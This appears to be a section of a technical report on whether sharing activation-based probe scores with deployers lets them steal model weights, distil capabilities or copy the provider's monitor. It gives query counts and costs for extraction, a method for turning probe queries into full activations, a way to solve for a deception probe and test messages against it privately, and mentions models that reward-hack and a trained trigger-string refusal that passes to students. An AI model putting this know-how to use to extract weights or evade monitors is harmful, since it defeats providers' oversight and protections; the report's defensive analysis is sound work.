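Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens to steer the model's choice of words. A customer could use this feature to bring each token into the top five in turn, read its log-probability, and correct for the adjustment. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models.

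| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of W, up to a change of basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers didn't recover W for the bottom three models, to avoid endangering the weights, and they deleted what they had recovered from the others. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

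Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same structure and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries. They were less worried about it. Each model's logits fill a different 4,096-dimensional (or 8,192-dimensional) slice of the space of possible logits, so a customer can use the slice as a signature to check which model is answering and whether the provider has changed it without notice. A bank that has just set its alarm thresholds would want to know about such a change.

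The 2024 attack recovered a model's width and its matrix W. The width is a trade secret and a useful clue to the total number of parameters. For a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, W holds 819 million numbers, about 1.2% of a model with 70 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning this layer. They cared more about having shown that an outsider could recover part of a deployed model exactly.

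Removing more of the ambiguity in W quickly becomes expensive as models grow. Nearly all current models rescale the final activation to a fixed length, so the possible activations lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. An observer who works out the ellipsoid's exact shape can narrow G down to an unknown rotation. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates that, at OpenAI's September 2025 rates, collecting enough responses would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model with a width of 8,192, which would need some 34 million complete sets of logits. Fitting that model's ellipsoid would then take thousands of years with the method they tested, although this is a long extrapolation from ellipsoids with at most 256 dimensions, and a better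 algorithm could reduce the time.

Adding noise to the logits protects a model's weights better than its width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added random noise to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64. The drop in the singular values shrank as the noise grew, but it still indicated the correct width even when the noise was as large as the logits. The error in the recovered weight matrix W rose in direct proportion to the noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the logits specifically to spoil rank estimates, which seems a more promising way to hide the width than noise alone.

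### Twenty fixed probe scores

The rank argument also applies directly to linear probes, because a probe's score, w·h + b, has the same form as a logit. The weight matrix has one row for each probe instead of one for each token.

If a provider designs 20 probes and returns all 20 scores, a deployer who sends a million prompts gets a table with 20 rows and a million columns. The table's rank can't exceed 20. That limit is far below the model's width, so there is no sudden drop to show whether the width is 4,096 or 8,192. The deployer can use the rank only to learn whether some of the probes are redundant.

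The width appears only when the number of independent linear outputs exceeds it. Even 8,192 scores wouldn't quite be enough. The rank would be 8,192, but the deployer couldn't tell whether the model or the list of probes had set that limit. With more probes than that, the extra scores become mixtures of the others and give the width away. (The constants b can raise the rank by one, but the deployer can remove them by subtracting one response from all the rest.)

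APIs usually return at most 20 log-probabilities per step, a limit that *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) also reports. These can reveal far more than 20 fixed probe scores, because the top 20 tokens change from prompt to prompt and a customer who can adjust the logits can choose which tokens to see. Over many calls, such a customer sees the outputs of 100,000 different rows of weights. So a provider has to count the different directions a customer can observe across all calls, even if each call returns only a few.

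A provider could exceed the limit by accident. If it designed a separate set of 20 probes for each of 410 deployers, they could send the same prompts and pool their scores, giving them 8,200 directions, just over the model's width. A provider that used one set of 20 probes and replaced them all every month would take 34 years to reach the same total, so ordinary maintenance wouldn't exceed the limit. Giving every deployer the same probes avoids the problem.

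This conclusion also holds for more elaborate probes. An attention probe isn't linear in the activations, but 20 of them still fill only 20 rows. The rank argument isn't enough to determine how much the strengths of named features reveal. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may hold a million features, far more than the model's width, but the autoencoder sets nearly all of them to zero for any given token, which breaks the simple linear relation.

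Giving a deployer 20 scores could still create risks other than model theft, such as helping the deployer reconstruct the probes.

### Probes that the deployer designs

The limit disappears if the deployer chooses the probe directions, because a probe with a single non-zero weight can read out one number of the activation. If the provider runs 20 deployer-supplied probes per call, reading all 8,192 numbers takes 410 calls with the same prompt, or $4.10 at a cent per call. If the provider returns a score for every token, the same 410 calls yield about 8.2 million numbers from a 1,000-token document.

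The deployer wouldn't have to work out the width. Writing a probe requires knowing how many weights it needs, so a provider that accepts deployers' probes in this form has to publish that number.

A rule against probes with only one non-zero weight would achieve very little. In a model with a width of 2, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) return 3 and 1 for the activation (2, 1). Half the sum of the scores is 2 and half the difference is 1, so the deployer has the activation back. In general, let the rows of a square table R be any 8,192 independent directions. The scores are s = R·h, and the deployer computes

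h = R⁻¹·s

Those rows could look like perfectly ordinary probes for deception, flattery or anything else.

A cap on the total number of directions does work. With 100 directions, the deployer can find h's projection onto a 100-dimensional subspace, but the scores give no direct information about the other 8,092 dimensions. These numbers probably overstate the protection somewhat, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a deployer trying to learn as much as possible would pick those. The cap also has to hold over months and across accounts. Carlini and colleagues point out the same problem with rate limits on logits, since an attacker can open several accounts and the provider would need to track all users' queries to notice.

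Limits on precision are weaker because they slow extraction without making it impractical. Suppose the provider returns only alarms from the deployer's probes but lets the deployer set the threshold. Each alarm then shows whether one number in the activation is above a chosen value, and the deployer can learn that number to 8 bits by halving the remaining range eight times. Reading a whole activation this way takes 8 × 410 = 3,280 calls instead of 410, and covers only one token at a time because the right thresholds differ between tokens.

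Carlini and colleagues did something very similar with logits. Even when they could see the model's chosen token but no log-probabilities, their most precise method recovered each logit to 18 bits with an average of 3.7 queries. The method worked because they could adjust the logits and find the point at which the model's choice changed. Rounding is much more effective when the provider fixes both the weights and the threshold, because the deployer can't follow a coarse result with a more precise query.

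The provider could also train each probe itself on examples the deployer has labelled. The deployer would then influence the probe's direction without setting it. Someone who submitted thousands of different training sets might still collect enough directions, but each would require a training run. Without knowing the probes' weights, they could recover the activations only up to a change of basis, the same ambiguity that affects W.

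### From activations to weights

The activation halfway through a large model is the combined result of billions of weights acting on the prompt, so an attacker can't work out individual weights from it alone. To recover a particular weight matrix, the attacker needs both its inputs and its outputs.

With both, the problem is one that schoolchildren solve. Suppose an unknown matrix M turns (1, 1) into (2, 4) and (1, 2) into (2, 7). The inputs differ by (0, 1) and the outputs by (0, 3), so the second column of M must be (0, 3). Subtract that from (2, 4) and the first column is (2, 1). For a larger matrix, put the inputs in the columns of X and the outputs in the columns of Y. Then

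Y = M·X, so M = Y·X⁻¹

Recovering a weight matrix that takes 8,192 inputs requires 8,192 independent pairs of input and output activations. Each token supplies one pair, so nine documents of 1,000 tokens each could be enough in exact arithmetic.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, showed that this works on small but complete language models. They studied a form of encryption that hides a customer's text from the provider and the provider's weights from the customer. Encrypted calculation is slow, and in earlier measurements the nonlinear steps, which are more complicated than multiplying by a matrix, caused 75% to 90% of the delay. Some designs therefore send the intermediate activations to the customer's computer, which carries out those steps without encryption. This exposes the inputs and outputs of every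 linear layer, so the designers shuffled each list of activations into a random order to protect the weights.

Li and colleagues realigned the shuffled lists, with fewer than 2% of the entries out of place, and then solved for the weights. They never learned the original order, so the rows and columns of the recovered matrices were still shuffled. The shuffling doesn't change what the model computes, as long as the order of each layer's outputs matches the order of the next layer's inputs.

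They tested the method on Pythia-70m and GPT-2. Pythia required 32,768 queries and GPT-2 about 49,000, which they priced at less than a dollar per model. These query counts were 16 times the theoretical minimum, because the activations they used were nearly identical and small numerical errors had a large effect. In most cases, the recovered weights differed from the true ones by between 0.0001 and 0.01.

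Those errors were small for each weight but added up across the layers. The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Version of the model | Perplexity, Pythia-70m | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Recovered, after brief extra training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The extra training took at most six minutes. The attacker ended up with a model that predicted text almost as well as the original, for roughly a dollar or two.

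These results don't transfer easily to activation signals, though they are worrying for anyone designing that kind of encryption. Both models are tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues report that accuracy falls as models get larger. The attacker also knew the architecture and saw the input and output of every linear layer, whereas a deployer who receives the residual stream after one layer sees a single point in the calculation. Even two neighbouring points wouldn't satisfy the equation above, because an attention step and a nonlinear feed-forward step lie between them.

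A provider could make weight recovery easy by mistakenly exposing activations at either end of the model. Before the first layer, a token's activation is its entry in the lookup table, so anyone who can read activations there can copy the table token by token. After the last layer, a deployer who has the final activation, as rescaled for the unembedding step, and the full set of logits has both the inputs and outputs of W and could solve for it exactly. The solution would have none of the ambiguity that Finlayson and colleagues estimated would cost more than $16 million just to reduce. Both mistakes are easy to avoid, since the probes described earlier for cyberattacks and high-stakes conversations read from layers well inside the model, and a provider has little reason to expose either end.

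### What remains out of reach

Recovering a full production model would require recovering the weights of dozens of attention and feed-forward layers. Researchers made real progress on both types in 2026, but their methods nearly always assumed access that no deployer would have.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, studied the feed-forward design used in Qwen, Llama and Gemma. This design multiplies its input by two matrices, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of the results, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and multiplies the product by a third matrix. They isolated single blocks from the models and could send each block any list of numbers, but could see only its outputs. For six layers of a small Qwen model, using very precise arithmetic, their copies reproduced the originals' outputs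 with a median error below 0.001%. The copies covered all 1,024 inputs but only 128 of the 1,024 outputs. They reported using between 9.9 million and 28.5 million queries per block.

Recovery was far less accurate when the Qwen block ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which is much closer to how companies serve models. The median error rose to 4.6%, only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched the originals exactly, and some of the recovered directions were almost completely wrong. That run covered only 192 of the inputs. An attacker who chained dozens of such copies together would have to deal with the errors from every one.

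Shi and Fu also write that nobody has solved the problem of getting a block's responses out of a complete model. If a provider let deployers read activations immediately around a block, they could see the block's outputs, but they still couldn't set its inputs directly. The method compares a block's response to some list x with its responses to −x and to lists that differ from x by tiny steps. A deployer can only choose tokens, and has to take whatever activations those tokens produce. Letting deployers edit activations as well as read them would remove much of this obstacle, so providers should be far more cautious about permitting edits than about permitting reads.

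Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, assumed the same freedom to choose a block's input. They attacked small image classifiers and recovered the directions of a block's first layer of weights from 8,193 queries, with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. When they fitted the rest of the block and put their copy into the classifier, it gave the same answer as the original more than 92% of the time. Rounding the outputs or adding noise disrupted the attack at first, but the alignment returned to about 0.91 when they took larger steps between queries. A level of rounding that defeats one version of an attack may therefore not stop another. The attack needs 2d² + 1 queries for a width of d, which is 8,193 for a width of 64 and about 134 million for a width of 8,192.

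A model splits each attention step among several heads, which run in parallel with their own weights and have their results added together. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a single head exactly, with a number of queries proportional to the square of the width. It also proves that exact recovery is impossible in general for several heads, because different sets of weights can produce identical outputs. For example, if two heads always pay attention to the same tokens, only the sum of their contributions affects the result, so no query can separate them.

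Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, got round this by treating such heads as one. With H distinct heads and a width of d, their method recovers the combined version with

4Hd² − 2H + 1

queries. For 64 heads and a width of 8,192, that is about 17 billion queries for one layer. The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any real numbers as input and gets back answers with no rounding at all. It establishes that the weights are there to be found in principle, and says rather little about whether anyone could find them through an API.

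Some weights may be impossible to recover from a model's outputs. Khilar built a toy model whose inputs used only 8 of its 64 dimensions. In one matrix just below the last layer, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights (87.5%) acted only on the unused dimensions, so changing them had no effect on any output and no set of queries could determine them. The proportion depends entirely on how the toy model was built, and a real model surely uses a larger share of its dimensions. The protection is also limited, because a thief doesn't need weights that never affect the output.

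Rounding can also reveal information that exact arithmetic would hide. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in theory an observer who sees only the probabilities, or only the chosen token, cannot learn the logits' actual values. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed that rounding on real computers exposes them. The numbers a computer can store are spaced further apart as they get larger, with the gap doubling at each power of two. When a customer adds a bias to a token's logit, the rounding of the sum therefore depends on the logit's original size, and this can change which token the model picks. Under the paper's stated assumptions about the arithmetic, an attacker could determine two logits in at most 52 queries.

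Chen and Gong then used the method to recover the whole output matrix of a small model, with 512 rows and 64 columns, using only the model's choices of token. As before, they recovered only the last layer, and only up to a change of basis. The limit on 20 fixed probe scores doesn't depend on exact arithmetic, because rounding can't add a 21st row to the table. But a provider that relies on a subtler argument would be wise to test it on the hardware and software it uses.

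Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a working copy. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used the hidden activations of small image classifiers and, at some stages, even the true weights. On a standard set of photographs, their two reconstructions agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time. They had adapted a method designed for attackers who see only the predicted label, so an attack designed around activations might do much better. On much simpler synthetic data, their copies agreed with the originals at least 98.9% of the time. The researchers caution that even this doesn't show that the weights are the same, though a thief who only wants a model that behaves like the original doesn't need identical weights.

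## Copying a model's capabilities by distillation

Someone who wants a cheap rival to a closed model can send it prompts, save the replies, and train their own model to respond the same way. This is called distillation, with the original model as the teacher and the new one as the student. Distillation already works with text alone, so the extra risk from an activation signal depends on how much better or cheaper it would make the student.

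### Three levels of supervision

With text alone, the student reads a prompt and predicts the teacher's reply one token at a time. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each token is

L_text = −ln q(y)

where y is the token the teacher wrote and q(y) is the probability the student gave it. Suppose the next word could be "dog", "cat" or "fox", the student's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher wrote "dog". The loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and it would fall to zero if the student became certain of "dog".

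Certainty would be a mistake if the teacher's own probability for "dog" was only 0.7. A distiller who has the teacher's logits can compute all of its probabilities, p, and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L_logits = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 0.085, and it reaches zero only when the student matches all three.

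Training on text would eventually give the same result as training on logits. If the distiller sent the same prompt thousands of times, "dog" would turn up in about 70% of the replies, and the average text loss would equal the divergence plus a constant that the student can't change (0.80 here). So the main benefit of logits is that the distiller needs fewer queries.

The third level uses hidden states, which is another name for activations. The distiller picks a layer in each model and reduces the squared difference between them:

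L_hidden = |P·h_teacher − h_student|² / d

Here d is the student's width, and the projection P is a table of weights that shortens the teacher's list to that width. If h_teacher is (2, 0, 1) and P has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), the projected list is (3, 0). A student activation of (2, 1) differs from that by 1 in each position, so the loss is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Distillers usually train P along with the student and discard it afterwards. They pair layers by relative depth, such as layer 3 of a 9-layer student with layer 12 of a 36-layer teacher, and add this loss to one or both of the others.

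Logits and activations come in one set per token, so the teacher and student models need to split text into tokens the same way. Swift and Psounis (2026) write in *RAPID* that this usually restricts both methods to models from one family, while distilling from text works with any teacher. This would hinder someone copying Claude into a Qwen model, but it may not stop them, because researchers have also distilled across families and tokenizers, as Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*.

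### How much hidden states help

In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (May 2026) introduced DMI-Lib, software that exports activations from a running model, and demonstrated it with distillation. Their teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. They first trained it on half of HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage from four options. They then made students by copying 9, 18 or 24 of the teacher's layers and trained the students on the same half. The table gives accuracy on the other half, where the teacher scored 77.0%.

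| How the student was trained | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits and hidden states | 36.2% | 55.1% | 64.8% |
| Logits only | 33.8% | 52.2% | 62.8% |
| Correct answers, without the teacher | 29.5% | 43.0% | 57.2% |
| No further training | 26.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |

Distilling from both hidden states and logits scored 2 to 3 points higher than distilling from logits alone. In Yu and colleagues' figures, the combined method beat training without a teacher by about 7 to 12 points. Their text gives a lead of 4–9% for both methods, but that range applies only to distilling from logits alone.

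These students were built from the teacher's own layers, so they started with the teacher's width and much the same coordinate system, an advantage a thief wouldn't have. The experiment also didn't include a student trained on text the teacher had generated, which is what someone distilling a closed model has today.

*DISTILLLENS* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) covers all three levels. The teachers were a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 6.7 billion, both with public weights. The scores are averages over five sets of instructions of Rouge-L, which measures how closely the wording of a reply follows a reference answer.

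| How the student was trained | GPT-2, 120M | GPT-2, 340M | TinyLlama, 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the teacher | 16.6 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| Teacher's text | 16.6 | 21.0 | 23.2 |
| Logits, best of five losses | 17.6 | 21.0 | 24.6 |
| Hidden states, squared error | 20.4 | 21.3 | Not reported |
| Hidden states, turned into token probabilities | 21.1 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| *The teacher itself* | *23.5* | *23.5* | *26.6* |

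Dhakal and colleagues got the best results with their own method, which multiplies activations from several layers by the unembedding matrix and compares the resulting token probabilities. A deployer wouldn't normally have the teacher's unembedding matrix. With squared error, which needs only the activations, the lead over the best logit method was 2.7 points for the smallest student but only 0.2 for the next size up.

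The scores also exaggerate how close the students came to their teachers. The 340-million-parameter student slightly beat its teacher on Rouge-L, but GPT-4o-mini scored the student's replies to one set of questions at 13.0 and the teacher's at 16.0.

In the same experiments, matching a single middle layer gave the smallest student 3.1 of the 3.6 points it gained from matching five, so limiting deployers to one layer might not reduce the benefit much. However, a distiller with logits could do just as well without any activations. In MiniLLM, an existing method, the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. MiniLLM scored 21.3 with the smallest student, slightly above the hidden-state method, though training was slower. Combining the two methods raised the score only to 21.9.

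Swift and Psounis's November 2026 results concern the resources needed for distillation. They distilled Gemma 3 4B into Gemma 3 270M and Qwen 2.5 3B into Qwen 2.5 0.5B, replacing the trained projection P with a suitably scaled table of random +1s and −1s. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection to a few hundred dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points. In the Gemma experiment, which reduced 2,560 numbers to 640, the lemma guarantees with 99% confidence that every distance among 40,000 points stays between 71.5% and 122% of its original value.

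When Swift and Psounis matched only the residual stream, the random and trained projections gave average scores within 0.13 percentage points of each other on four reasoning tests, and the random version had 6% to 8% fewer parameters to train. But the averages were all between 26% and 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice question. They also didn't train a student without hidden states for comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether hidden states helped.

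All the teachers in these experiments were open models with at most 8 billion parameters. There is no good evidence on whether a frontier model's activations would be more useful to a distiller, because they contain more to learn, or less useful, because a much smaller student couldn't reproduce them.

### How much text already carries

The content of a teacher model's text may matter more for distillation than access to the signals behind it, such as logits. Ghita and colleagues at NVIDIA distilled Qwen3-32B into smaller student models that sort financial headlines into 35 categories. Students trained on logits for the category label alone lost general knowledge as the training set grew. Students that also learned from the teacher's reasoning regained some of the general knowledge they had lost when the researchers shrank them.

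At the largest training sizes, students trained on reasoning as plain text did better on general knowledge than students trained on reasoning with logits. Reasoning with logits still gave the best results on the headlines. The comparison isn't clean, because the text-only students updated a small set of added weights, while the others updated the model itself. Still, the result helps explain why providers withhold reasoning text so carefully.

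Text can also transmit behaviors the teacher's owner never meant to pass on. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to refuse any request that ended in a rare string of letters. Small students refused such requests about 10% of the time without the teacher, 62% after learning from the teacher's text, and 95% after learning from both its text and its logits.

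### Embeddings as an activation signal already on sale

Deployers can already buy embeddings, which come almost directly from a model's activations. An embedding model converts a passage into a single list of numbers, typically computed from the model's last layer, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search engine embeds all its documents in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. The provider can't withhold these numbers because the customer is paying for them.

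In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied the leading embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere, which returned 3,072 and 1,024 numbers per passage, respectively. They collected embeddings for about 8.7 million passages and search queries, at an estimated cost of $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. They then trained BERT-large, an older open model with 340 million parameters, to minimize the angle between its embedding of each text and the API's. Renting a graphics processor for the 268 hours of training would have cost about $198, so each copy would have cost less than $300 in total.

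The table gives search quality on a scale from 0 to 100, based on how well the ten highest-ranked documents answer the query.

| Model and test | Original | Copy embeds only the queries | Copy embeds everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, same kind of text as in training | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| Cohere, other subjects | 52.8 | 51.9 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI, same kind of text as in training | 71.7 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
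| OpenAI, other subjects | 52.5 | 47.4 | 46.7 |

The copies matched the original or came close on familiar text, but lost nearly 6 points on other subjects. Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's, probably because it was built on BERT, like the copies. Tamber and colleagues guessed that it was built on BERT from Cohere's published tokenizer. With only 100,000 training examples, a smaller copy of Cohere's model scored 67.5 on familiar text, while the equivalent copy of OpenAI's scored 59.4. A student apparently learns much more easily from a teacher that shares its origins, which is another reason to doubt that the gains in Yu and colleagues' experiment would carry over to a thief.

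The theft was cheap, but the thief wouldn't have gained much, because someone with the skill to steal an embedding model could have trained a better one without stealing. Tamber and colleagues mention that other researchers had trained an embedding model from an even smaller BERT and scored 55.1 on a standard search benchmark, where OpenAI's model scored 55.4 and Cohere's 55.0.

Activations from the middle of a chat model are also harder to exploit than embeddings, which are the whole product of an embedding model. A student that reproduces a middle-layer activation still has to learn what the remaining layers do with it, and then write the reply.

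### The reported campaigns and the dispute over them

The large distillation campaigns that US companies have reported since then targeted chat models and used their text outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
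|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe rewrites |

The total averages about 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Providers that want customers have a hard time keeping such accounts out. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to access.

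In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses the six companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and describes distillation as the core of their AI strategy.

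China's embassy in Washington had denied such accusations earlier in the year. TechRadar quotes the embassy's statement that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

The accusers object that the companies used false accounts and resellers to take restricted capabilities in breach of the terms of use. Anthropic calls distillation itself "widely used and legitimate" and notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The US agencies also accept that the technique is legitimate. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, addresses the charge that American companies are hypocritical because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

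It is less clear how much distillation helped. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. The same article reports that the US government believes DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and notes that the gain from a given distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside. Settling the question would require comparing the same model trained with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies could do.

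Distillation was probably one factor among several. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so billions of distilled tokens can be only a small part of the data, though possibly the most valuable part. A developer also has to choose the prompts, train the base model and run the reinforcement learning. But these companies considered text alone worth the trouble of running thousands of accounts, which matters more to a provider deciding whether to share activation signals.

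### Scores as free quality labels

A distiller has to decide which replies to train on, because a student model that learns from wrong answers will give more of them. Even a single number per conversation, such as a probe score, could help with this. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, using it as a reward model (a model whose scores steer another model's training). At a cent per call, grading 16 million replies this way would cost $160,000, while a probe score would come with each reply at no extra charge.

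Scores would help a distiller most with faults that other checks miss. A distiller can run the code in coding transcripts and discard whatever fails its tests, but reward hacking produces code that passes them. If a closed model reward-hacked as often as the open models that Goodfire tested, a student model trained on its transcripts would learn to do so too.

Suppose half of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and an alarm catches 43% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. Discarding the flagged transcripts leaves 495 honest ones and 285 with cheating, so the share with cheating falls from 50% to 37%. A distiller who had the probe's scores could choose a much stricter threshold, since losing good data does them little harm. If they removed 90% of the transcripts with cheating and 30% of the honest ones, 50 with cheating and 350 honest ones would remain, and the share with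 cheating would fall to 12.5%. These percentages are invented, but a score would have this advantage over an alarm for any reasonably good probe.

The value of the scores to a distiller also depends on which text the provider scores. If the provider scores only the model's own replies, a distiller can use the scores to filter training data. If it also scores the prompt, the distiller can paste in the student model's output and use the score as a reward. That reward might be unreliable, though, because a probe trained on the model's own deception or cheating may not work on text the model didn't write.

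Distillers have other ways to get quality labels. They can check math answers by computer, use an open model to grade essays, or pay for grading as DeepSeek did. Probes also make mistakes. So free scores would mostly save money, and $160,000 is not much to a company training a large model.

### What each signal would add for a distiller

An alarm would add very little, since it carries a single bit and the provider decides where the threshold lies.

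A score for the whole conversation would be a better filter, but its value would depend on what the probe detects. A distiller could make good use of a score for reward hacking or wrong answers, but would learn hardly anything from a score for high-stakes topics they couldn't get from reading the prompt.

A distiller could use scores for each token to find where a long task went wrong and keep, for example, only the first thirty steps of a coding session. The scores could also serve as extra training targets, but twenty scores would cover only about 0.2% of the directions in an activation of 8,192 numbers. Entire activations added only 2 to 3 points in Yu and colleagues' experiment, so twenty directions chosen to detect misbehaviour would probably add far less.

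Text descriptions of activations would be easier to use than numbers, since they require neither a matching tokenizer nor a projection. Most would repeat what is apparent from the reply. But a description that revealed the steps behind an answer could help a distiller more than a long list of probe scores, given how much reasoning text helped Ghita and colleagues' student models.

Raw activations would help a distiller most, but the best estimate is a gain of only a few points over logits, and it comes from small open models with favourable starting conditions. Activations would also be awkward to collect, because one layer's activations for 16 million replies of 1,000 tokens would fill about 260 terabytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for the text. However, a distiller could collect them for a small fraction of the replies and reuse them to train every later student. Yu and colleagues list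 this reuse among the advantages of storing activations.

Deployer-supplied probes could provide nearly the same thing. Swift and Psounis used 40,000 training examples. At 20 probes per call, recovering the full activations would take 410 calls per example, or 16.4 million in total. That is about as many calls as in all the campaigns that Anthropic reported, and would cost $164,000 at a cent per call. But Swift and Psounis found that a random projection to 640 dimensions worked as well as a trained one, so a distiller could submit 640 random directions as probes and use the scores directly. This would take 32 calls per example and cost $12,800 in total.

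A cap on the number of directions would also help here. For 40,000 activations at the same 99% confidence, the theorem gives no guarantee below about 310 directions, so a deployer limited to 100 would have no assurance that the scores preserved the structure of the activations. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and real activations might keep their structure quite well when projected onto fewer directions.

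## Copying the monitor itself

Someone who sees twenty fixed probe scores can learn a great deal about the probes but very little about the model's weights, and the scores would add little to a distilled copy of the model. With a working copy of the bank's deception probe, they could test thousands of messages in private. The quality of that copy depends mainly on whether they can compute the model's activations.

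### Solving for a linear probe

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a customer can work out a simple classifier's weights from a few of its answers. Their easiest target was logistic regression, which has the same form as a basic linear probe. It computes s = w·x + b for a list of inputs x, then converts s to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

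An attacker who sees p can undo the conversion:

w·x + b = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A returned score of 0.786, for example, means that s is 1.3. Each known input and its score give one linear equation in the weights and b. With d weights there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent equations are enough to solve for them.

Suppose a linear probe reads a two-number activation and returns a score of 1.3 for (1, 1), 1.8 for (2, 1) and 2.3 for (1, 2). Going from (1, 1) to (2, 1) adds 0.5 to the score, so the first weight is 0.5. Going from (1, 1) to (1, 2) adds 1, so the second weight is 1. The weights contribute 1.5 to the score of 1.3 for (1, 1), so the bias b is −0.2.

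Tramèr and colleagues tried this on classifiers they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same answer as the originals on every input they tested. The number of queries depends only on the number of weights, so spending more on training data gives the owner no extra protection. They also copied a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon's machine-learning service in 70 seconds for seven cents.

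### Why the attack needs activations

In those attacks, the customer supplied the input x. A probe's input is an activation, which the deployer of a closed model never sees. Each conversation gives one equation but adds 8,192 unknowns, so 10,000 conversations give 10,000 equations and about 82 million unknowns.

Even if a provider published all 8,192 of the probe's weights, outsiders couldn't use them to score messages unless they could also compute the model's activations.

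A deployer could solve for the weights of the provider's probe if the provider also released activations from the same layer, or let the deployer read them out with its own probes. At 20 probes per call, reading every activation in nine 1,000-token documents takes 3,690 calls, or about $37 at a cent per call. Those activations and the provider's score for each token are enough to determine the weights. The deployer would still have to buy activations for every new message it wanted to score, so it couldn't test messages in private.

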